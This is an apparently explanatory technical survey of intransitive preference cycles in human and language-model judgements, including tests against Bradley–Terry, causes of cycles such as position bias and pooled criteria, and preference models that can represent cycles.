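Bradley–Terry can also fail because its logistic curve is wrong. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a baseline that allows any rising curve from score gaps to choice probabilities. They order the items by Borda score and look at each set of three, *i*, *j* and *k*, in that order. Any model that gives each item one score plus independent noise from a common distribution implies strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that *i* should beat *k* at least as often as *i* beats *j* and at least as often as *j* beats *k*. They average the shortfalls from this condition over all the sets and compare the result with data simulated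 from the baseline. Rejecting the baseline rules out more than just Bradley–Terry, but it need not mean that there is a majority cycle. For example, if *i* beats *j* 60 per cent of the time, *j* beats *k* 60 per cent and *i* beats *k* 55 per cent, the strong condition fails, but the weak condition holds because *i* still beats *k* more than half the time.

A more practical test is to set aside some annotators, fit both models to the other annotators' votes, and compare their prediction losses on the votes held back. Setting aside people instead of individual votes prevents the free model from lowering its loss by memorising one person's habits. The free model must also avoid predicting 0 or 100 per cent, since a single contrary vote would then give it an infinite loss.

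Each extra parameter raises the expected loss on new votes by about 1/(2*N*) per vote, where *N* is the number of votes used for fitting. In the 60 per cent example, the free model's advantage is only 0.0022 per vote, so it predicts better only with more than about 76 votes per pair. An analyst with 20 votes per pair would get better predictions from Bradley–Terry, even though it is slightly wrong.

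### Cycles in one person's choices

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the best-known evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences. He used five gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Eight people chose between each pair 20 times. Several preferred the larger prize in neighbouring pairs, where the chances were close enough to ignore, but the better chance in distant pairs, where the difference was large enough to matter. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they showed signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

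In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They point out that a person whose ranking changes from moment to moment can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding a cyclic preference. Someone who switches evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produces the same two-to-one cycle as the three groups in the first section.

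Such a mixture can go only so far. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so a mixture of rankings must satisfy

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2.$$

This is the triangle inequality, and it has to hold in both directions around every set of three options. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* states that for up to five options, choices that satisfy these inequalities are consistent with some mixture of rankings. In that study, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe changed their minds a great deal but did not show cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many of the studies meant to reveal cyclic preferences were also consistent with a mixture of rankings.

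The same inequality applies to pooled votes. In the colour example, the shares around the cycle are 1, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to exactly 2, the limit. If a large dataset gave three shares of 0.7 around a cycle, they would add up to 2.1, and no population of annotators with consistent rankings could have produced them.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) criticises the reanalysis for treating each choice as a fresh random draw from a mixture, and contrasts it with another approach. Average shares can hide cycles. Someone whose preferences cycle in one direction on half the days and in the other direction on the rest has a share of 50 per cent on every pair, which satisfies the inequality. To detect such cycles, an experimenter must examine a person's choices on the different pairs together, instead of averaging them over sessions.

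Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and fitted each person's choices with a model of how people compare prizes and chances. The model fitted most people well, and many of them predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. This is consistent with Regenwetter and colleagues, who accept that such violations occur but deny that they prove a cyclic preference. More broadly, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations as relatively scarce. Tversky designed his gambles to produce a cycle. Developers don't choose the responses that annotators compare in that way, so his results are a poor guide to how often annotators contradict themselves.

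### Majority cycles in elections

In the election data from the first section, large political elections almost always had a Condorcet winner, while small online polls often had none. Andrew Myers, who runs the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, also found that cycles were rarer in polls with more votes. Among the 10,354 non-political polls he examined, cycles appeared in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

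Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from real ranked ballots, each with 350 to 1,957 voters, and found cycles in 0.7 per cent of them. Adrian Van Deemen's survey of earlier studies reports 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle.

The fall in Myers's figures is what we would expect if many cycles in small polls come from chance, although small and large polls may also differ in their subjects and number of options. A cycle can be fragile even in a large electorate. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, three candidates formed a cycle in which one of the majorities was only 48 votes (11,370 to 11,322). If all 22,692 voters had tossed coins, the typical margin would have been about 150 votes.

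An election officer can ignore this because the people who voted are the electorate. A developer usually hires annotators to represent a much larger population, so a margin like that would not show what most of that population prefers.

### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, which can judge every pair cheaply. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three answers were non-transitive for 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, depending on which models had written the answers. The rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality, as we would expect if the non-transitivity arose by chance.

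GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles at rates between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent, not far from the 25 per cent that coin tosses would give. Swapping the answers' positions changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96 per cent of instructions, so it was mostly responding to position. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the swap, so position bias does not explain all the cycles.

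When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between 20 models over all instructions, they found no majority cycle in any of the 1,140 possible sets of three models. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent of the time. Such differences made the rankings depend on the opponent. When the researchers ranked the models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn, only 20 per cent of the models kept the same place throughout.

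Both judges are several generations old, and better models seem to produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured 20 models' own preferences on a set of Quora questions and found that more capable models were less likely to produce cycles (correlation −0.67) and had stronger preferences (correlation 0.51). The stronger preferences may explain the drop in cycles. A model that chooses one option 95 per cent of the time will produce fewer chance cycles than one that chooses it 60 per cent of the time, even if both have a consistent underlying order. Position bias also contributes to the correlation between capability and cycles. Without the models most affected by it, that correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

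Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates between 4.7 and 15.3 per cent for language models that judge long answers. A rate in that range could come from chance, position bias or a real cyclic pattern, so it needs to be compared with one of the baselines above.

Chawla and colleagues supply such a baseline. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks, which covered jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated each choice with four wordings and both orders. In nearly all combinations of open-weight model and task, their test rejected every statistical model that assigns each item one score. When they held the wording and order fixed, it still rejected at the 1 per cent level throughout. In most of these cases, sampling noise around one score is therefore not enough to explain the choices. But the rejections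 include city populations, which have a correct order, so a sensible ranking can exist even when the choices depart from a single score.

### Human judgements of model responses

There is very little evidence on the case that matters most for reward modelling, where several people vote on three or more responses to the same prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Even researchers who model cyclic preferences have had to construct their own cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, builds its cyclic test sets by combining UltraFeedback's separate scores for different criteria, rather than using cycles observed in human votes.

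The closest evidence concerns whole language models, with votes pooled over many prompts. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) fits a model that gives each contestant two numbers, *u* and *v*. If every *v* is 1, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and the more the values of *v* vary, the more room the model has for cycles. The values were close to 1 for votes collected inside real applications but more spread out for Chatbot Arena. The comparison used only pairs of models with more than 2,000 votes, so small samples probably don't explain the difference. A spread in *v* suggests that cycles may exist, but the comparison does not measure how often majority cycles occur or test whether they exceed chance.

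*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examines sets of three models in which one beats a second and the second beats a third. It reports that, under one way of scoring Chatbot Arena votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking keeps this order in 77 per cent of the sets. The other 23 per cent need not be cycles, because a fitted ranking can reverse a majority even in a table with no majority cycle, as it does with red and blue.

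Chawla and colleagues also analysed human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, and their mixture model needed the equivalent of about 2.6 different rankings to describe them. But the participants were deciding whom a runaway car should hit, not which of two answers was better. Nobody yet knows whether majority cycles affect 1 per cent of prompts or 20 per cent. An audit sample of the kind described earlier could measure the share for a particular developer at moderate cost.

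### Why more responses mean more cycles

A theorem seems to make this measurement unnecessary. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if at least three annotators rank *n* responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere in the pooled table is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches certainty very quickly as the number of responses grows. They conclude that, with high probability, no reward model can capture human preferences.

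Dividing the responses into separate groups of three shows why something like this must hold. If there are three annotators and all rankings are equally likely, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a majority cycle, independently of the others. With *n* responses, the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)<sup>*n*/3</sup>, which is 84 per cent for nine responses and 0.3 per cent for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower because responses from different groups can also form cycles.

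Liu and colleagues extend the result to annotators who tend to agree. Each response *i* has a positive weight *λ<sub>i</sub>*. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the second from those that remain, and so on. They call this the Luce model. An equivalent description, which their proofs use, gives each response a random waiting time that is exponentially distributed with rate *λ<sub>i</sub>*, and the annotator ranks the responses by who arrives first. The chance that *i* arrives before *j* is

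$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}=\sigma(\log\lambda_i-\log\lambda_j).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log *λ<sub>i</sub>* as the reward. The population in the theorem therefore has no cycles, and one reward per response describes its pairwise preferences exactly. The cycles appear because a small, fixed number of annotators is an imperfect sample of that population. They are real if the developer cares only about the preferences of those particular annotators, but they are sampling error if the annotators represent a wider public.

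In the theorem, the number of responses grows while the number of annotators stays fixed, so it does not describe the effect of adding annotators. In the Luce version, the constants depend on the number of annotators. With a fixed set of responses whose weights all differ, adding annotators eventually makes the majority preferences match the order of the weights, and the cycles vanish. If all the weights are equal, as in the simpler version of the theorem, the chance of a cycle does not vanish, because the weights give no order to match.

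The theorem also requires the weights to stay between two fixed bounds, so responses must get closer together as their number grows. Suppose the best response beats the worst 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, and the other responses' rewards are evenly spaced between them. Each response beats the next 56 per cent of the time if there are nine responses, but only 50.5 per cent of the time if there are 101. Three annotators cannot establish the order of responses this close, though getting it wrong hardly matters.

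Liu and colleagues prove a similar result about Condorcet winners. With three annotators, the chance that some response beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of responses, and with larger fixed panels the rate approaches 1/*n*. This holds even if one response has a larger weight than the rest, because among enough other responses there will be one that two of the three annotators happen to prefer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice annotators usually rank only a few responses.

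The Luce model is more useful as a baseline for testing than as evidence of cycles. It generates consistent individual rankings whose pairwise probabilities follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so an analyst with complete rankings can use it to simulate comparable data. The analyst fits the rewards, draws a waiting time with rate *e*<sup>*r<sub>i</sub>*</sup> for every response and annotator, pools the resulting rankings, and counts the majority cycles. Repeating this a thousand times gives the approximate distribution of cycle counts expected by chance. For example, three annotators with no shared preferences among nine responses will form an average of 84/18, or about 4.7, three-response majority cycles, so finding five in a real panel of three would be no reason to abandon a single score.

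## Deciding whether a cycle is error or information

Random mistakes can produce a majority cycle in a small sample, but not in a very large one. If each response has a single score and every judgement adds independent noise of the same kind, the higher-scoring response in each pair wins more than half the votes when the sample is large enough. A majority cycle that remains after the tests in the previous section therefore probably has a systematic cause. The cause may be the screen layout, the criteria annotators apply, differences between groups of annotators, or facts the annotators knew that are missing from the model's input.

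### Presentation order

Suppose a quarter of annotators always choose the response on the left. The rest prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 60 to 40, which is consistent with the ranking A, B, C. The interface always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A.

| Pair | Original layout | Sides swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| B over C | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
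| C over A | 55% | 30% | 42.5% |

The original layout produces a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Swapping the sides reverses the cycle, and averaging the two layouts recovers the ranking. The analyst can treat a cycle that reverses like this as error. With these preferences, the original layout produces a cycle whenever more than a sixth of annotators always choose the left.

Testing each order separately does not remove position bias, because the bias is present in both. Chawla and colleagues tested language models' choices within a fixed order and still found inconsistencies, so mixing two orders was not the cause, though position bias could have been. An analyst has to average the results from the two orders or include the effect of position in the model.

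### Different criteria for different pairs

An annotator may judge one pair mainly on accuracy and another mainly on tone. Suppose three responses have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two annotators can give responses A, B and C the same scores for accuracy, clarity and tone, yet have preferences that form opposite cycles because they combine the scores differently. One goes by the largest difference and prefers A to B on accuracy, B to C on clarity, and C to A on tone. The other picks the response that is better on more criteria and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

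To check for this, the analyst asks annotators to judge each criterion separately. If those judgements give consistent rankings and only the overall judgements form a cycle, the cycle comes from how annotators combine the criteria. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses the same mechanism to build its cyclic test sets, picking three responses so that each beats the next on a different criterion and recording only those wins.

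Several criteria can also produce a cycle when no human judges anything. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat the metrics in a benchmark as voters and the language models as candidates. They use HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Three of the models have these results in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
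|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The cycle would remain even if every running time changed by 5 per cent, so small timing errors do not explain it.

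Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six and three models with complete data. With 22 models, that gives about 30,000 chances to find a cycle in each subject. This shows that cycles among metrics are easy to find, but not that a typical comparison contains one. When they tested 83 sets of models, some chosen and some random, three accuracy metrics always gave a consistent ranking. Mixes such as one accuracy metric with time and length failed to give one in 19 per cent of cases.

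Even an accurate measurement may not deserve the same weight as the others. In the formal logic example, a one-letter answer takes one byte, so a one-character difference in length counts as much as a 25-point difference in accuracy. The cycle contains no error, but a developer who cares little about length has no reason to preserve it. Gordienko and colleagues suggest reducing the candidates to the smallest group whose members beat everything outside it, then choosing within that group by what the application needs, which means choosing GPT-4 if the need is accuracy.

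### Groups with different rankings

When two more people joined the original five in the colour example, the seven together produced a majority cycle. Splitting their votes into three groups removes the cycle, because each group has a clear ranking. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue; three rank them blue, red, green; and two rank them green, blue, red.

The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the votes, by something like country or expertise, because a fine enough split removes any cycle that consistent people produce together. Random groups of the same size provide a comparison. If 700 people had these rankings in the same proportions, two random halves would almost always both keep the cycle. If the chosen split removes it, chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the analyst can confirm the result with new annotators.

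If the dataset records nothing about the annotators, a statistical model can infer groups from the choices. Chawla and colleagues do this with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which each comparison comes from one of several score lists. They applied it to human choices about whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favours sparing lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15 per cent. These components describe patterns in the choices. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the components and that correlated noise could look like several rankings.

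### Context the model does not see

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines pairs that annotators judged for helpfulness with pairs they judged for harmlessness. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions. Response A gives them in full, B gives a few hints, and C refuses. Annotators asked about helpfulness rank the responses A, B, C, and those asked about harmlessness rank them C, B, A. If the developer collects helpfulness judgements for A against B and B against C, but harmlessness judgements for C against A, the pooled votes form a unanimous cycle even though every annotator has followed the instructions correctly.

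The three shares around this cycle add up to 3. Under the triangle inequality in the previous section, the total cannot exceed 2 if everyone has a consistent ranking and answers the same question. A total well above 2 is therefore a reason to look for instructions or conditions that differ between pairs.

The analyst can test for missing context by adding it to the model's input and refitting. Here the model would learn one set of scores for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and neither would contain a cycle. Any extra input can improve the fit to the training data, so the analyst should also refit with the context labels shuffled and compare the two models on new votes.

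### The case for removing cycles as noise

Halpern and colleagues describe the usual view behind reward modelling, in which annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise in observations of a shared truth. On this view, a cycle contains no information about the correct ranking, so a model should ignore it.

In the layout example, this is correct. The bias towards the left response adds 25 percentage points to the difference between the two layouts on each pair, in the same direction around the loop. This circulation doesn't affect a Bradley–Terry fit, which ranks the responses A, B, C in either layout. But position bias is not always cyclic. If the interface always put A on the left, A would gain votes against both rivals, and removing cycles would leave that advantage in place.

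The noise view also has a more general defence. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if unrecorded influences add independent noise with the same distribution to every response, then under mild conditions the fitted ranking matches the order of average utility. The noise view is therefore sound under this assumption, but it also rules out majority cycles in a large sample.

Some developers remove cycles before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *ELSPR* for data used to train language models as judges. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models in both orders, and recorded a tie if the order changed the result. Their method finds groups of answers in which chains of wins or ties lead from every answer to every other. It then ranks the answers in each group by their wins and discards the judgements that contradict this ranking. About 80 per cent of the data remain.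 Ranking by wins is close to Copeland's rule, so cleaning the data this way also involves choosing an aggregation rule. If three answers form a cycle and have equal wins, the method treats them as tied and drops every judgement between them.

Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the original and cleaned data. The share of answers in non-transitive groups fell from 64.3 per cent with the original data to 50.5 per cent with the cleaned. Removing a random fifth of the data had little effect. The shares look high partly because two ties and a win can count as non-transitive, as when the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. They are not comparable with the previous section's rates for sets of three.

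After cleaning, agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent, or about 15 of the 2,500 human labels. Cleaning apparently did no harm, but this is weak evidence that the cycles were errors. The human labels covered only two answers per question, so we can't tell from them whether people's preferences would have formed the same cycles. The discarded judgements also came from a single AI judge, and cycles in many people's votes could have different causes.

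There is evidence against treating most disagreement among human votes as error. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and assigned one or more causes to each.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

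The "errors" are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators, and agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that annotators are mostly misreading a quality they would otherwise agree on.

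### The case for keeping cycles as preferences

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. They argue that such a model can capture any pattern in the preference data, including cycles, but they leave open whether individuals have cyclic preferences. The next section covers how they train the language model against this preference model.

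The main example from Munos and colleagues has three types of people and three responses. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If 32 per cent of people are type 1 and the other types have 34 per cent each, the first response gets a slightly higher reward than the others, so a policy that only maximises reward always produces it. If type 1 becomes slightly more common than the others, this policy switches entirely to the second response. With the original shares, the policy that Munos and colleagues propose produces the three responses with probabilities of 34, 34 and 32 per cent, and these change gradually as the population changes.

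This is a good argument against letting a tiny difference between groups decide the result, but it holds only if the votes already reflect what people want. In the layout example, the same method would learn a cycle created by the quarter of annotators who always chose the left option.

The later paper *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) also starts from the claim that human preferences are not transitive in general, citing a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption of transitivity too, but lists the reinforcement of annotators' biases among the risks. Keeping cycles is therefore safest after the analyst has ruled out causes that nobody would want a model to learn.

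### The case for tracing cycles to pooling

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the instruction, a fact about the user, or a passing lapse of judgement. If *u*(*a*, *z*) is the utility of response *a* in context *z*, the share of votes for *a* over *b* is

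$$P(a \succ b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)=u(b,z)\big].$$

If *z* has three equally likely values, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the pooled votes favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one, even though no single context contains a cycle. On this account, the cycle may arise because the data combine answers to different questions, even if nobody made a mistake or holds cyclic preferences.

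Pooling can also hide how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent, average utility rises by 1.2 units, but users vote against including it by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

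Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. The researchers then calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The remainder, 1 − *r*², measures the effect of hidden context.

They tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the model which instruction the annotators had followed. In the mean-and-variance version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. It also dropped in the other version, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41, so both versions had detected that the combined data lacked information.

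The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one, and how often it matched annotators' choices on ordinary helpfulness data.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
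| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed list of scores, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using a very low score from each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of scores reduced the problem, but learning the range alone did not. This method penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. That is sensible for safety, but it would also penalise a joke that some people love and others dislike.

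Zhang and colleagues later retested the mean-and-variance version and found that it picked the annotators' preferred response only 53 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 57 per cent on HelpSteer2, against 66 and 68 per cent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Their own version also uses ties and strengths of preference, and allows for annotators judging similar responses alike. It matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy and was better at finding pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 at finding these pairs on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a version that predicts ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are too low for either version to replace collecting several judgements per pair.

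Giving each response a range of scores also doesn't adequately model cycles. The mean-and-variance version always predicts a majority for the response with the higher mean, so it cannot represent a majority cycle. The version with a fixed list of scores can represent weak cycles. If A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, all with equal chances, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine. But this version cannot represent a cycle of two-to-one majorities, because it draws the two scores independently, when in reality the same person judges both responses.

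### Why the votes alone may not reveal the cause

Suppose that in a very large dataset, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. At least four different populations could have produced this cycle. The table shows what the analyst would find by asking more questions, assuming annotators do not remember their earlier answers.

| Population | Change their answer when asked again | Choose "no preference" if allowed | Form a cycle when judging all three pairs |
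|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups with firm rankings ABC, BCA and CAB | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses afresh each time, with a two-thirds chance of following the cycle on each pair | 44% | 0% | 33% |
| A third firmly follow the cycle, and the rest have no preference and toss a coin | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Two thirds firmly follow the cycle, and a third firmly follow its reverse | 0% | 0% | 100% |

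If each annotator judges one pair once, the four datasets look the same. More votes of that kind cannot separate them.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what can be known about one pair. They represent each person's average choice by a number *m* between −1 and 1. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the mean of *m*. Asking the same person twice also reveals its variance, *τ*, which measures lasting disagreement between people:

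$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

where the first *D* is the chance that two different people disagree and the second is the chance that one person gives two different answers. In all four populations, two different people disagree 44 per cent of the time. In the population where everyone chooses afresh, one person's answers differ just as often, so *τ* is zero. With three firm groups, one person's answers never differ, so *τ* is 0.89. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option reveals how many people have no preference, and that the analyst needs both the option and the repeated questions to recover everything in their model.

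That model treats each pair separately, so it cannot distinguish the three groups with firm rankings from the people with firm cyclic preferences. To tell them apart, the analyst has to ask the same person about all three pairs.

An analyst who knows only the pooled votes cannot tell whether anyone's preferences are cyclic. In the original colour example, before two more people joined, if all five people are consistent, the margins imply that two rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. But the same margins would result if two people ranked them red, blue, green, one ranked them blue, red, green, and two had cyclic preferences, choosing red over green, green over blue, and blue over red.

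*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of estimators cannot use anonymous data to recover how much reward differences vary between people, but that pairs of choices by the same person are enough. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per annotator, or one choice of the best of three responses, can identify the mix of annotator types. In the models behind these results, however, every annotator has a reward for each response, which excludes people with firm cyclic preferences.

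An analyst who repeats a question should swap the left and right options the second time. Otherwise, an annotator who always chooses the left will give the same answer twice, and the formula would count that habit as lasting disagreement. Waiting a long time before repeating the question also helps, because annotators who remember their first answer will seem more certain than they are.

### Whether better prediction settles the question

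If a model with cycles predicts new votes better than a single score does, it captures a regularity in the votes, but the layout example shows that the cycle may not be a real preference. The table gives the average prediction loss per vote for two models trained on the original layout. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every vote gives 0.693.

| Model | New votes, same layout | New votes, sides swapped |
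|---|---|---|
| Free probability for each pair | 0.637 | 0.795 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.683 | 0.683 |

The free model wins easily on new votes from the same layout because it has learned the left-hand bias, but it does worse than chance when the sides are swapped. A more informative test therefore uses votes collected under different conditions, with the order, wording or annotators changed.

Even a regularity that survives such changes may be a mistake, and predicting a mistake accurately is not a reason to train a model to reproduce it. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and found that their mixture of rankings predicted language models' choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Some of the largest gains were on the half-lives of isotopes, which have a correct order. In a similar task on city populations, one version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver,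 the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third in two of its inferred rankings and forty-first in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

A cycle may be real even if modelling it does not improve predictions, because a small cycle can take many votes to estimate. Testing predictions can help an analyst decide whether a pattern is stable, but whether it deserves weight depends on its cause and on what the developer wants the model to do.

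### Choosing what to do with the cycle

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for handling disagreement on a pair. If many people have no preference, the developer should ask for more information or abstain. If people have lasting differences, the developer should personalise the model. Otherwise, the developer should treat the disagreement as noise. They tested the rule only on simulated data designed to match their theory. The rule also needs an exception for questions with correct answers, where people can disagree persistently because some of them are wrong. The table extends the rule to cycles.

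| Finding | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle reverses when the sides are swapped | Presentation order | Treat it as error and average the two orders |
| Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but overall judgements form a cycle | Different criteria for different pairs | Decide how much each criterion should count, then combine the scores |
| The cycle disappears within recorded groups but not within random ones | Groups with different rankings | Keep the groups' votes, and personalise the model or choose an aggregation rule openly |
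| The cycle disappears when the model receives more context | Missing information | Add the context to the model's input |
| People often change their answers or choose "no preference" | Weak preferences | Allow ties and avoid training the model to favour one response strongly |
| The question has a correct answer | Shared mistakes | Correct the labels, however predictable the mistakes are |
| The same people repeat the same cycle with order, criteria and context held constant | Cyclic individual preferences | Use a model that can represent the cycle if it affects the choice of response |
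| Each annotator judged only one pair, once | Unknown | Collect repeated judgements and complete sets of three before deciding |

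## Keeping the cyclic component in the preference model and the policy

Suppose a cycle remains after the checks in the previous section, and the developer wants the language model to respect it. Training the reward model for longer won't help, because no set of scores can represent a cycle. The developer needs a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The developer also needs a new training objective for the policy, since there is no longer a reward to maximise.

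### Scoring pairs instead of responses

The most direct preference model is a network that reads the prompt and both responses together. It can represent any table of preferences, but its prediction for A against B may contradict its prediction for B against A, so the developer should run both orders and average the results. Comparing every pair among nine responses then takes 72 runs of the network, two for each of the 36 pairs, while scoring the responses with a reward model takes only nine.

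The General Preference Model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids both problems. It reads each response once, turns it into a vector *v*, and scores a pair by

$$s(i,j)=v_i^{\top}W v_j,\qquad W^{\top}=-W,\qquad P(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(s(i,j)\big).$$

The condition on the matrix *W*, called skew-symmetry, means that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, so the predictions for the two orders always add up to 1. In two dimensions, with *v* = (*a*, *b*), the score can be written as

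$$s(i,j)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j=L_iL_j\sin(\varphi_j-\varphi_i),$$

where *L* is a vector's length and *φ* its angle. One response beats another if the anticlockwise turn from the first to the second is less than half a circle. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle therefore play rock, paper, scissors.

| Response | Angle | Vector | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (0.895, 0) | B |
| B | 120° | (−0.447, 0.775) | C |
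| C | 240° | (−0.447, −0.775) | A |

A's score against B is 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447), or about 0.69. This is log 2, so the model predicts that two in three people prefer A to B. The other two pairs give the same result, so the model reproduces the two-to-one cycle exactly, whereas a Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses equal rewards.

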